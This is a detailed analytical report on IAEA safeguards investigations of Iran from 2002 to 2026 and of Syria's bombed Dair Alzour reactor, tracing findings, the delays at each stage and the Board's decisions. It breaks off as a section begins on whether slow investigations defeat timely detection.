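The IAEA has been investigating Iran for most of the time since 2002, first over a secret enrichment program and weapons research, and since 2019 over uranium traces at undeclared sites. Since June 2025 its inspectors have also been unable to check declared uranium that they used to verify regularly. Only in this last case has the IAEA missed a timeliness goal. In the earlier investigations, it had reason to suspect a problem but needed years to reach a judgement.

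### From the 2002 disclosures to the file closed in 2015

The first public sign of Iran's secret enrichment work came from an exiled opposition group, not from inspectors. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran revealed an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. According to Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program*, the enrichment work had begun more than ten years earlier, in the late 1980s, with equipment and material from Pakistan and China.

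By November 2003 the Secretariat had given the Board a detailed list of Iran's breaches. Britain, France and Germany were then negotiating with Iran to suspend enrichment, and the Board delayed finding Iran in non-compliance. It made that finding on 24 September 2005, 37 months after the disclosures, and relied on the breaches the Secretariat had listed 22 months earlier. About four months later, in February 2006, it reported Iran to the Security Council.

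Questions about weapons research took another decade. In 2011 the agency published a long annex of information indicating that Iran had run a structured program on nuclear explosives until the end of 2003 and might have continued some of the work (IAEA, 2015). In its final assessment, in December 2015, the agency found that some work had gone on after 2004 but had no information on any after 2009, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program*.

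The Board then closed the matter, 123 months after its finding. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*, the 2015 nuclear deal, which limited Iran's enrichment in return for sanctions relief, could not take effect until the Board had done so. Iran never admitted to a weapons program, so the case ended with the agency's own judgement, and diplomacy largely determined the timing.

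### Four undeclared locations

In 2018 Israel seized an archive of Iranian documents on weapons work. The IAEA now holds the whole archive, according to *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025). In September 2018, after the seizure, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iran was hiding nuclear equipment and material in a warehouse at Turquzabad, a district of Tehran. In 2019 the IAEA began asking Iran about possible undeclared material and activities, eventually at four places.

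The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2025) reports that satellite images showed people scraping and landscaping the ground at Turquzabad from early November 2018. Inspectors took samples there in February 2019, about five months after Netanyahu's speech. Iran later told the Board that it had given full access when asked, so the agency's own preparations presumably account for most of that time.

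The samples contained particles of processed uranium. Some were natural uranium, some were slightly depleted, and others were low enriched uranium with traces of uranium-236, an isotope that forms mainly inside reactors. The IAEA concluded that shipping containers at the site had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both. It thinks workers took some of the containers apart there and moved others away intact in 2018, to a place it has not identified.

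Iran described Turquzabad as an industrial area where businesses store detergents, food, tires and scrap. It said a tenant had altered the land slightly before returning the property to the landlord. In June 2023 it told the IAEA that it had exhausted its efforts to find out where the particles came from. Two months later it said workers had dismantled all the containers at the site, and it promised information about where the pieces had gone. The agency was still waiting for that information in February 2025. The investigation of Turquzabad was delayed because the site was cleared before inspectors arrived and because Iran's answers did not account for the uranium.

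**Varamin.** The IAEA believes Varamin was a pilot plant that operated between 1999 and 2003, turning uranium ore into uranium oxide and, in laboratory amounts, into uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. Iran demolished most of the buildings in 2004.

The IAEA asked for access to Varamin and another site, Marivan, in January 2020. Iran refused for seven months, then let inspectors in that August. Iran said a business at Varamin had extracted sodium sulphate, a common industrial salt, until this became uneconomic in 2004. The agency found no trace of sodium sulphate, but it did find man-made uranium particles consistent with conversion work.

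The IAEA also found signs that containers from Varamin had ended up at Turquzabad. But the work it thinks Iran did at Varamin would not have produced all the types of uranium particle found at Turquzabad, so at least some of that uranium must have come from elsewhere.

**Marivan** refers to an explosives test area and a nearby support site. Albright and colleagues report that the IAEA first requested access in 2019 and that Iran razed the support site soon afterward. Inspectors visited both sites in August 2020 but could not enter the control bunker, which Iran later demolished.

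The agency assessed that Iran had carried out explosive tests at Marivan in 2003, four of them with full-scale hemispherical implosion systems. It also thought Iran had planned a "cold test", a trial of a complete device with natural or depleted uranium in place of the weapons-grade core, but had no information on whether that test took place. Iran said the buildings had belonged to a mine, the blasts had disposed of old munitions, and scrap collectors had torn down the abandoned building.

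In spring 2023 Iran offered a possible explanation for the depleted uranium particles that inspectors had found at Marivan. The IAEA then stopped treating the question as outstanding, about 33 months after the inspectors' visit, but it did not change its view of the explosive tests.

**Lavisan-Shian.** Iran leveled this former research center in Tehran in 2003 and 2004. Inspectors visited in June 2004, but according to Albright and colleagues, Iran had cleared the site so thoroughly that they could not take useful samples, and it refused them access to the rubble. When the IAEA took up the question again, it saw no point in another visit.

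In January 2022 the IAEA told Iran it believed that people at Lavisan-Shian had drilled a disc of natural uranium metal into flakes and treated the flakes chemically at least twice. It then dropped the question, because Iran was providing too little information and too much time had passed. Albright and colleagues stress that the IAEA's description of the Lavisan-Shian and Marivan questions as "no longer outstanding" does not mean Iran has resolved them.

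### A shortage of about ten kilograms

The IAEA also found that uranium was missing from a declared laboratory in Tehran, the Jabr Ibn Hayan Multipurpose Laboratories, and eventually connected the shortage to the undeclared locations. The laboratory had sent solid waste and pieces of uranium metal to a conversion plant at Isfahan, where workers dissolved them. Iran declared that the dissolved material contained 302.7 kilograms of natural uranium, but when inspectors checked it at the plant in March 2022, they found a different amount.

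Iran corrected the plant's accounts in February 2024, which settled the mismatch there. But the correction meant that the laboratory's waste had contained less uranium than Iran declared in 2003 and 2004. By May 2024 the IAEA had traced the shortage to experiments in making uranium metal between 1995 and 2000, and judged it too large to be measurement error. Iran answered in October and November that the calculation was wrong and wanted to reopen the accounts it had corrected in February.

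According to Albright and colleagues, the IAEA assessed that the laboratory had made about 10 kilograms of undeclared uranium metal and that the metal processed at Lavisan-Shian was part of it. Ten kilograms of natural uranium is about a thousandth of a significant quantity:

10 kg ÷ 10,000 kg = 0.001

The agency lists a mismatch between two countries' shipping records only if it is at least twice that amount. The metal was a concern because the IAEA assessed that Iran had used some of it to make neutron sources for explosive tests. In a weapon, such a source releases a burst of neutrons to start the chain reaction.

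No inspection schedule is designed to catch a loss this small. The agency found it more than twenty years after the experiments, by comparing old declarations with new measurements.

### Five resolutions before a finding

The Secretariat told the Board about the Turquzabad particles on 7 November 2019, nine months after inspectors collected them. The Board adopted its first resolution on the matter on 19 June 2020, while Iran was still refusing access to Varamin and Marivan. Iran let inspectors in about two months later, so the resolution may have helped.

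The Board did not adopt another resolution for two years. In March 2021 Britain, France and Germany dropped a resolution they had planned, to avoid disrupting efforts to revive the 2015 deal, from which the United States had withdrawn in 2018. The investigation became a sticking point in those talks. The German broadcaster DW reported that Iran demanded that the IAEA end it, and that the agency replied that it had to be able to account for all nuclear material.

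Iran had meanwhile made follow-up harder. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, under which inspectors had visited the undeclared locations, and it has not allowed a visit under the protocol since. Iran described its decision as a lawful response to the American withdrawal and to Europe's failure to make up for it.

On 8 June 2022 the Board expressed "profound concern" that Iran had not cooperated enough. On 17 November it decided that action by Iran was "essential and urgent", the wording of the emergency provision in paragraph 18 of the model safeguards agreement. But it did not make a finding for another 31 months.

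During those months Iran offered to cooperate more than once. In a March 2023 joint statement with the IAEA, it promised further information and access. The agency recorded limited progress until June and very little afterward. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors. Its safeguards agreement permits this, but Director General Rafael Grossi complained that it seriously affected inspections, especially at the enrichment plants. In May 2024 Grossi took concrete proposals to Tehran, but technical talks scheduled for later that month never happened.

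The Board repeated its demands on 5 June 2024. On 21 November it asked Grossi for a full assessment of past and present questions by spring 2025. A comprehensive report would presumably help governments that wanted a finding against Iran to win the votes they needed. But the report took six months, and the Board chose to wait for it when it could have used paragraph 19 of the model agreement to report Iran to the Security Council earlier.

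### What the IAEA concluded in May 2025

The comprehensive report, GOV/2025/25, is dated 31 May 2025. In it the IAEA concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan, and possibly other places, had been part of an undeclared "structured nuclear programme" that Iran carried out until the early 2000s. Some of that work had used undeclared nuclear material. Iran had then kept unknown nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment, or both, at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018. The agency does not know where those items are now. (In his statement to the Board on 9 June, as published by the IAEA (2025), Grossi named Turquzabad instead of Lavisan-Shian among the places in the program.)

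The IAEA could not determine whether Iran had used up the undeclared material or mixed it with declared material, or whether it was still outside safeguards. Albright and colleagues also describe evidence in the report that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents, including questions that inspectors were planning to ask. Knowing these questions in advance could have let Iran prepare its answers and its sites.

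The agency also found "no credible indications" of an ongoing, undeclared structured program. Kelsey Davenport treated this finding as critical in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* and noted that American intelligence agencies agreed. The violation was therefore old, and the agency reached a settled judgement about it 75 months after the first samples at Turquzabad, far longer than laboratory work alone would have taken.

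On 12 June 2025, twelve days after the report, the Board found Iran in non-compliance. According to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*, 19 members voted in favor, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and 11 abstained. The Board based the finding on Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities. It separately found, under Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, that the IAEA could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. It left any report to the Security Council for a later resolution.

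Outside experts disagreed about the timing. Albright and colleagues wanted the Board to report Iran to the Security Council at once, and argued that the 2005 finding had led to a stronger investigation. Davenport agreed that Iran had clearly violated its obligations, but thought that censuring Iran during its talks with the United States would probably lead it to expand its program or cooperate less. On the day of the vote, Iran announced that it would equip a new enrichment plant and install better centrifuges at an existing one. This fits Davenport's prediction, but the head of Iran's nuclear agency said the new site had already been built, so Iran must have decided to build it before the vote.

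### Iran's reply

Iran had answered the comprehensive report on 3 June in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which the IAEA circulated as INFCIRC/1297. Iran maintained that it had declared all its nuclear material and activities and that nobody had shown any diversion to military purposes. It also correctly noted that the NPT does not prohibit enrichment to 60%.

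Iran's main legal objection was that the Board had closed these matters in December 2015. This has some merit, because the alleged neutron sources and explosive tests belong to the same weapons work that the IAEA assessed then. Davenport answers that the current investigation concerns nuclear material, which Iran must account for regardless of when or why it used it. Iran could account for it without confessing to a weapons program. In addition, the IAEA collected the particles at Turquzabad and Varamin after the 2015 decision.

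Iran also objected that the report covered all four locations even though only two were still open. But the Board had asked for an assessment of "past and present" issues, which included the two the agency had stopped pursuing.

Iran argued that much of the evidence came from Israel, an enemy that had killed its scientists and sabotaged its plants. This objection has less force for Turquzabad, where inspectors collected the particles themselves, though Israeli information may have led them there. The account of the tests at Marivan seems to depend more on photographs and documents, which Iran calls forgeries and which inspectors could not check against an intact site.

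Iran considered sabotage the most probable explanation for the particles. It showed what it called traces of sabotage to a senior IAEA official on 28 May 2025, three days before the report came out, and offered more documents later. Sabotage could explain uranium dust at a warehouse, but it would not by itself explain why the ground needed scraping or where the containers went. According to Iran, the IAEA also claimed to have found particles with the same signature at Turquzabad and at the Tehran laboratory. If the particles did match, a saboteur would have needed uranium like the laboratory's. Iran replied that it had never received any information about such a match.

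Iran's reply was stronger on procedure. Iran complained that the agency had not asked it about the neutron sources or cylinders of uranium hexafluoride at Varamin before including them in the report. Albright and colleagues also list some of the equipment at Varamin among the report's new information. The Additional Protocol entitles a state to be asked first, so the complaint would matter if accurate. Iran made the same complaint about the uranium disc at Lavisan-Shian, but the agency had told it about the disc in January 2022.

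Iran argued, about the missing uranium, that the laboratory's material had been under IAEA seal since 2003. That doesn't settle the dispute, because the experiments ended in 2000 and material could have left the laboratory before the agency sealed it.

### Declared uranium that nobody has checked

Inspectors continued their routine work at declared plants throughout these disputes, and the IAEA acknowledged in the comprehensive report that Iran was still cooperating on routine safeguards. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025, of which inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms. The agency therefore had a precise account of the material that Iran could most quickly turn into weapons, even while it was failing to get an explanation for the uranium traces.

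That account ended when Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board's finding. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and they lasted until 24 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

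Inspectors should check this stockpile every month because it amounts to more than ten significant quantities. By 13 November 2026 they had not checked it for 17 months. The Board can tell that the goal has been missed without laboratory results or a judgement about an old program. In June 2026 the IAEA had already called the verification "long overdue" by its standard practice, and it could give no information about the stockpile's size, composition or whereabouts.

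The agency has had some access since the attacks. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections at all declared facilities. By November inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the attacks had not hit. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution demanding information about the stockpile, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day. Further American and Israeli attacks on 28 February 2026 stopped inspections again. Inspectors returned to the nuclear power plant at Bushehr in early June, and it was still the only place they were inspecting when the Board met that November (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

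The longer the material goes unchecked, the harder it becomes to reconstruct what happened to it. Inspectors normally rely on "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record from seals, cameras and repeated checks showing that material is where they last saw it. The IAEA has lost this record for the material at the bombed plants. If inspectors returned and found only 300 of the 440.9 kilograms, the missing 140.9 kilograms would contain 84.5 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 3.4 significant quantities. Bombs might have buried or scattered that uranium, or somebody might have taken it. The IAEA would have to investigate, so the missed checks would have led to another slow investigation.

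### The enrichment plant at Isfahan

Iran declared the new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. The agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), in November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it held nuclear material.

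Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in a network of tunnels at Isfahan. Iran had also stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in tunnels there. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed vehicles regularly moving around the tunnel entrance, and asked to visit the tunnels and the plant. Iran replied that both had come under illegal attack. The agency has also had no access since February 2021 to the workshops that make Iran's centrifuges, so it lacks a current count of them. It therefore cannot rule out that Iran has uranium, centrifuges and a place to use them together.

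The plant stayed undeclared for so long partly because Iran and the IAEA disagree about which reporting rule applies. In 2003, Iran accepted modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to tell the IAEA about a new facility as soon as it decides to build it. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying that rule and returned to an older one, which normally requires design information at least 180 days before nuclear material arrives. The IAEA considers modified Code 3.1 still binding because Iran cannot change it without the agency's consent. If Iran had followed it, inspectors would have learned of the plant before construction began.

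### Why inspections have not resumed

In a letter of 2 February 2026, Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while it is under attack or threat of attack. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, had told the IAEA's general conference in September 2025 that the safeguards agreement has no provision for such a situation, according to the military news site Space War.

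The argument has some merit. The IAEA has called the situation unprecedented, and its members have repeatedly declared attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities illegal. The attacks of February 2026 came two days after a round of talks between Iran and the United States. Iran might reasonably fear that if it told inspectors exactly where its uranium was, the information would reach the governments that had bombed it.

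But the IAEA maintains that a state cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances. Some of its requests would not require a visit to a damaged site. Iran's agreement requires it to report "without delay" on the affected facilities and their material, and it has not done so. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) says the agency offered to examine the design of the Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran, but inspectors have still not seen the plans. Iran has also kept inspectors away from undamaged facilities, although it let them into Bushehr after reporting several attacks on the site.

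The attacks therefore explain why inspections stopped, and the threat of more explains some of Iran's reluctance to resume them. Iran's own decisions account for much of the delay since. Iran's ambassador told the Board in September 2026 that safe access was "materially impossible". President Masoud Pezeshkian said later that month that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which suggests that Iran is also withholding access as a bargaining chip. The four Western powers told the Board in November that there was "no current technical reason" to keep inspectors out.

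The Board took 15 months after its June 2025 finding to report Iran to the Security Council, compared with four months in 2005 and 2006. In June 2026 it again demanded access and an account of the uranium, but stopped short of a referral, as the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) recounts. (In the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), Davenport and Shaghayegh Chris Rostampour date the non-compliance finding itself to June 2026, but the IAEA's own documents place it a year earlier.)

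Britain, France, Germany and the United States then proposed a referral to the Security Council in the draft resolution GOV/2026/60. The Board adopted it on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and 8 abstentions. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, the Board asked Grossi to report this resolution and earlier ones to the Council, including the 2025 finding. Russia and China can veto any new Security Council measure, and they joined Iran in stating that the referral had no legal basis. Two months after the vote, the IAEA was asking Iran to consider "incremental steps" toward access.

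### Dates and intervals

Intervals are rounded to the nearest month, and some overlap.

| From | To | Months | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz and Arak revealed, August 2002 | Non-compliance finding, September 2005 | 37 | Investigation, then the Board's choice to wait during talks |
| Non-compliance finding, September 2005 | Weaponization questions closed, December 2015 | 123 | Iran's denials; closure tied to the nuclear deal |
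| Netanyahu's allegation, September 2018 | Samples at Turquzabad, February 2019 | 5 | Probably the IAEA's preparations |
| Samples at Turquzabad, February 2019 | Secretariat informs the Board, November 2019 | 9 | Probably laboratory work and questions to Iran |
| Access requests for Varamin and Marivan, January 2020 | Visits, August 2020 | 7 | Refused access |
| First Board resolution, June 2020 | Next resolution, June 2022 | 24 | The Board's choice to protect talks |
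| Visit to Marivan, August 2020 | IAEA drops the question, spring 2023 | 33 | Cleared site; late explanation |
| Samples at Turquzabad, February 2019 | Comprehensive report, May 2025 | 75 | Cleared sites, implausible answers, no follow-up access |
| Board calls action "essential and urgent", November 2022 | Non-compliance finding, June 2025 | 31 | Implausible answers; the Board's choice to wait |
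| Non-compliance finding, June 2025 | Referral to the Security Council, September 2026 | 15 | The Board's choice |
| Inspections stop, June 2025 | Highly enriched uranium still unchecked, November 2026 | 17 | Military attacks, then refused access |
| Isfahan plant declared, June 2025 | Plant still uninspected, November 2026 | 17 | Military attacks, then refused access |

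## Syria: from the reactor bombed in 2007 to the case closed in 2026

The IAEA Board closed its long investigation of Syria on 9 September 2026, the same day it reported Iran to the Security Council. The investigation concerned an entire reactor, which Israel had bombed before inspectors saw it. The agency took about three years to judge what the building had been, and it did not see the reactor's fuel until 15 years after that.

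### The strike and the first reports

Israeli aircraft destroyed a large box-shaped building in eastern Syria on 6 September 2007. The IAEA calls the site Dair Alzour, and others call it al-Kibar. Israel did not publicly admit the strike until March 2018. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008), satellite images show that construction began between 26 April and 4 August 2001. Syria had therefore been working on the building for about six years without declaring it.

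The United States gave the IAEA its information on 24 April 2008, more than seven months after the strike, alleging that the building had been a reactor that was not yet running and held no nuclear material. Later information described a gas-cooled reactor with a graphite core, built with North Korean help and not set up to produce electricity. North Korea has a similar reactor at Yongbyon.

By then Syria had cleared the site. The IAEA's 2011 report of the same title describes satellite images of Syria's efforts to recover equipment from the ruin and cover parts of it. Within seven weeks of the bombing, Syria had demolished and buried the rest. The American information reached the IAEA about six months after most of the physical evidence was gone. The agency complained that the use of force and the late information had "severely hampered" its work. If a government had told the agency about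 the building before the strike, inspectors could at least have asked to visit it while it was still standing.

### The visit of June 2008

On 2 May 2008 the IAEA asked to visit Dair Alzour and three other places that some governments had linked to it. Syria agreed only to the Dair Alzour visit. Inspectors went there on 23 June. According to the IAEA, Syria gave them unrestricted access to all the buildings on the site and let them take samples.

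Syria let inspectors see the bombed site when they first asked in 2008, but refused a second visit and access to the other three places, the debris and any supporting documents. Some later accounts get this wrong. Davenport (2026), in *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*, writes that the Syrian government refused the first request. The visit was of limited use because the building no longer existed. Satellite images of the other three places showed landscaping and the removal of large containers shortly after the IAEA's request, though the agency accepted that this might have had nothing to do with the reactor.

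The IAEA gave Syria the laboratory results on 22 October, four months after the visit. The samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria replied that the uranium must have come from the Israeli missiles. It pointed out that one sample held three particles while four others, taken within 30 meters, held none.

The agency later judged from the particles' shape and distribution that they were unlikely to have come from the missiles. It had planned to ask Israel about the munitions, but Israel supplied no further information. The samples also contained graphite and stainless steel. Both were consistent with a reactor but did not prove there had been one, because the graphite particles were too small to test for purity and the steel could have had other uses.

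### How the IAEA reached "very likely"

Syria said the building had been a military installation connected with missiles, so Syria did not owe the IAEA any more information. The agency replied that comprehensive safeguards agreements make no exception for military sites, and offered to protect Syria's secrets during a visit. Syria did not substantively discuss the building's purpose after June 2008. The IAEA's reports from 2008 to 2012 describe repeated requests for access but no special inspection, which is the procedure its agreements provide for such refusals.

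The agency therefore had to rely mostly on evidence that Syria could not remove, such as satellite images, photographs, purchasing records and its own notes from 2008. Some of the images came from governments that were accusing Syria, so the agency bought its own radar image of the ruin, which matched the other images as far as its resolution allowed.

The water pipes were probably the best evidence. Before the strike, pumps at the site could supply the building with river water, and another pipe led from the building back to the river. The system had enough capacity to cool a reactor producing 25 megawatts of heat. Syria said the pumps supplied a civilian water treatment plant about five kilometers away, but they were not connected to it before the strike. Afterward, Syria removed parts of the return pipe and laid a new pipe to the plant.

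Syria's atomic energy agency had also bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at stopping radiation. Syria said the barite was for radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. The buyers stopped the remaining deliveries after the bombing. The purchases are suggestive evidence at most, because barite has many ordinary uses.

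On 24 May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. It noted that safeguards cannot provide absolute proof and that it must draw reasonable inferences from the information it has. It had too little information to judge the other three places.

In the same report, the agency settled a smaller question. In 2008 and 2009 inspectors had found uranium particles at a miniature research reactor in Damascus that did not match Syria's declared material. Syria first blamed laboratory reference materials or a transport container, but the samples supported neither explanation. In November 2009 it admitted that staff had made tens of grams of a uranium compound from yellowcake, a concentrate of uranium ore, produced at Homs. Inspectors visited Homs on 1 April 2011, and less than eight weeks later the agency returned the matter to routine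 safeguards. Syria could settle this question just by admitting to a small experiment, but settling the larger one would have meant admitting to a secret reactor.

### The finding and the years without progress

Two days after the May 2011 report, Syria wrote that it was ready to cooperate fully. The Board did not wait to see whether it would, and voted on 9 June to find Syria in non-compliance for building the reactor in secret and withholding its design information. It reported Syria to the Security Council and the General Assembly, and the UN (2011) lists a letter of 16 June from the Secretary-General passing the papers to the Council. The IAEA mentions no measure by the Council in its later accounts of the case.

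Syria's offer led to a meeting in Damascus in October 2011. Syria was willing to let inspectors return to Dair Alzour under certain conditions, but refused to discuss the other three places (IAEA, 2012). The agency rejected the conditions and proposed more talks. In February 2012 Syria replied that it would answer in detail later, citing the security situation in the country, which was sliding into civil war.

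By August 2012 the IAEA had received no new information that affected its judgement. The case stayed on the Board's agenda, and the IAEA's chronology lists three or four statements to the Board that mentioned Syria in each year from 2015 to 2024. Inspectors had still not seen any of the three places they had asked to visit in May 2008.

### Samples, a new government and a letter

Progress began while Bashar al-Assad was still in power. According to the IAEA's September 2025 report, Director General Grossi took the initiative, and Syria agreed in March 2024 to help clarify the open questions. Inspectors took samples at two of the three places in late June 2024 and at the third in October. The agency did not return to the bombed site in 2024, although Davenport and others describe these samples as coming from there.

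One of the three places yielded many particles of processed natural uranium. *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (Shetty, 2025) reports that Grossi told the Board some were consistent with turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide, an early step toward reactor fuel.

Assad fell in December 2024, before the IAEA had presented these results to Syria. Grossi presented them to the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, on 4 June 2025. Al-Sharaa promised full transparency, and inspectors took more samples at the contaminated location the next day. The new authorities said they had no information that could explain the uranium.

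On 17 July 2026, Syria wrote to the IAEA about a site that the agency had not listed in the case. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) places the site outside Damascus and reports that Israel and the United States had been watching a storage facility called "Site 99" for two years. If the two countries did not share what they knew, the IAEA was again waiting for information that its own members had.

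Grossi visited the new site in August. *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that inspectors had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material. An American official had told Axios that the material included yellowcake. Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, of which 55 tonnes were in finished fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste. The IAEA installed cameras there and placed the material under safeguards.

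The agency also worked out what the three original places were for. One was used to make fuel or prepare uranium for it, according to ABC News' *Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour under Assad* (2026). The other two temporarily held construction materials, and Syria had planned to reprocess the reactor's spent fuel at one of them.

### How firm the reactor finding is

The IAEA set out its conclusions in a confidential report on 1 September 2026, and journalists who saw it described the main finding differently. Murphy (2026) wrote in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* that the agency had confirmed the building was a reactor under construction. Eight days later, Murphy wrote in *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* that the agency had confirmed the building was "very likely" one.

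The agency's wording was cautious on one point and firmer on another, which helps to explain why accounts of its findings differ. It called the cooling system that workers had dug up at Dair Alzour "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor", but it also wrote that it was "able to establish" that the former authorities had failed to report facilities. *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026) reports that the agency listed the reactor, a fuel fabrication plant and the fuel store among those facilities. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) describes the agency as confirming its previous assessment.

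The IAEA therefore seems to have kept its 2011 judgement and supported it with better evidence. The fuel is stronger evidence than the pipes because Syria's only declared reactor is a miniature one that could not have used 55 tonnes of fuel rods. It is hard to see what the rods were for if not the bombed reactor.

On 9 September the Board adopted by consensus a resolution proposed by Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia. It stated that Syria was no longer in non-compliance because it had supplied the missing accounting reports and design information. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe*, the draft ended the provisions of the 2011 resolution but encouraged Syria to continue the excavation.

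### Seventy-three tonnes and a one-year goal

A significant quantity of natural uranium is 10 tonnes, so the hidden store was a large one by the IAEA's measure:

73 tonnes ÷ 10 tonnes = 7.3 significant quantities

This does not mean that Syria was close to having seven weapons. Nobody can make a bomb directly from natural uranium metal. Syria would first have had to run the fuel through a working reactor and then separate the plutonium, and after September 2007 it had no such reactor.

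The IAEA's timeliness goal for declared natural uranium is one year. Syria's store stayed unreported for almost 19 years, counting from the 2007 strike to the letter of July 2026. The true period is probably longer, because Syria had little reason to make fuel for the reactor after Israel destroyed it.

The IAEA's timeliness goal covers only declared inventories. This uranium had never been declared, so the 18-year delay does not count as a missed goal.

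Meanwhile, inspectors continued to check what Syria had declared. They verified the inventory of the miniature reactor in Damascus in June 2012 and again in May 2025. They could have met every timeliness goal at that reactor while 73 tonnes of uranium lay behind walls outside Damascus.

Syria had no Additional Protocol, so inspectors had fewer rights to look for the store. Even with a protocol, they would have needed some reason to choose that building.

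### Three years to a finding and eighteen to a resolution

| From | To | Months | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction begins, mid-2001 | Israeli strike, September 2007 | 73–76 | Syria hid the project |
| Strike, September 2007 | United States informs the IAEA, April 2008 | 8 | Governments held back information |
| United States informs the IAEA, April 2008 | Visit to Dair Alzour, June 2008 | 2 | Exchange of letters |
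| Visit, June 2008 | Results given to Syria, October 2008 | 4 | Probably laboratory work |
| United States informs the IAEA, April 2008 | "Very likely" judgement, May 2011 | 37 | Cleared site, unsupported answers |
| Judgement, May 2011 | Non-compliance finding, June 2011 | Under 1 | – |
| Request to visit three other places, May 2008 | First samples there, June 2024 | 194 | Refused access, then civil war |
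| Non-compliance finding, June 2011 | Board ends the case, September 2026 | 183 | Refused access and civil war, until the government changed |

The Board reached its finding just over three years after the IAEA received the American information, and nearly four years after Israel bombed the reactor unilaterally. This was slower than in the North Korean case of 1992 and 1993, but the agency had to work without an intact building, the documents or a cooperative government. The evidence found in 2026 supports the agency's judgement.

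Full resolution took more than 18 years from the same starting point, and the IAEA could do little to speed it up. The Assad government opened three places in 2024, so it might eventually have cooperated further. But it had denied the reactor for 16 years, and the samples it allowed did not lead inspectors to the fuel. The decisive letter came from the new government, which had not built the reactor and had its own reasons to cooperate. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Charles Lister of the Middle East Institute describes the new authorities as eager to settle nuclear and chemical weapons questions that could hold back Syria's return to international standing. The Board closed the case 54 days after the letter.

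In the Danish Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Nordic and Baltic States* (2026), eight governments called the outcome a victory for the credibility of safeguards. They have a point about the accuracy of safeguards and the Board's decision to keep the case open until Syria was ready to answer. But the outcome is much weaker evidence that the IAEA can make an unwilling government answer, because Syria changed its position only after new rulers took power.

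### What is still unknown

The IAEA has not publicly explained where the uranium came from. It concluded that the fuel was made in Syria, but the ore, concentrate or metal could have been imported. Inspectors saw only some hundreds of kilograms of yellowcake at Homs in 2004, far too little to make 73 tonnes of metal. In Farrey (2026), *Syria*, Britain told the Board that there was "a wider story to be told" and asked for updates on the material's origin.

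North Korea's part is also unclear. The United States accused it of helping to build the reactor, but Assad's government denied this. It matters beyond Syria whether anyone supplied the uranium or planned to help with reprocessing, because the same supplier could have had other customers. Grossi said the reactor was well suited to making material for weapons and "almost completed", but that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged".

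The IAEA was still waiting for some sample results when the Board voted, including those from two other places where inspectors had found no nuclear material on 19 August. Syria still has no Additional Protocol, which the European Union and others urged it to adopt. Until it does, the Secretariat can conclude only that Syria's declared material, which now includes the 73 tonnes, is in peaceful use.

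## Whether years of investigation defeat the purpose of timely detection

A critic could use the Iranian and Syrian cases to argue that safeguards fail at their main task:

1. Safeguards exist to detect violations in time, and so to deter them.
2. Detection is in time only if other governments can still act before the violator has a weapon.
3. Governments can act together only after the IAEA has explained the anomaly or the Board has made a finding.
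4. Explaining an anomaly or reaching a finding takes years.
5. Slow investigations therefore defeat the purpose of timely detection.

The claims about purpose and timing are mostly right. But governments have often acted without a settled answer, and some investigations have taken only months.

### What timely detection is for

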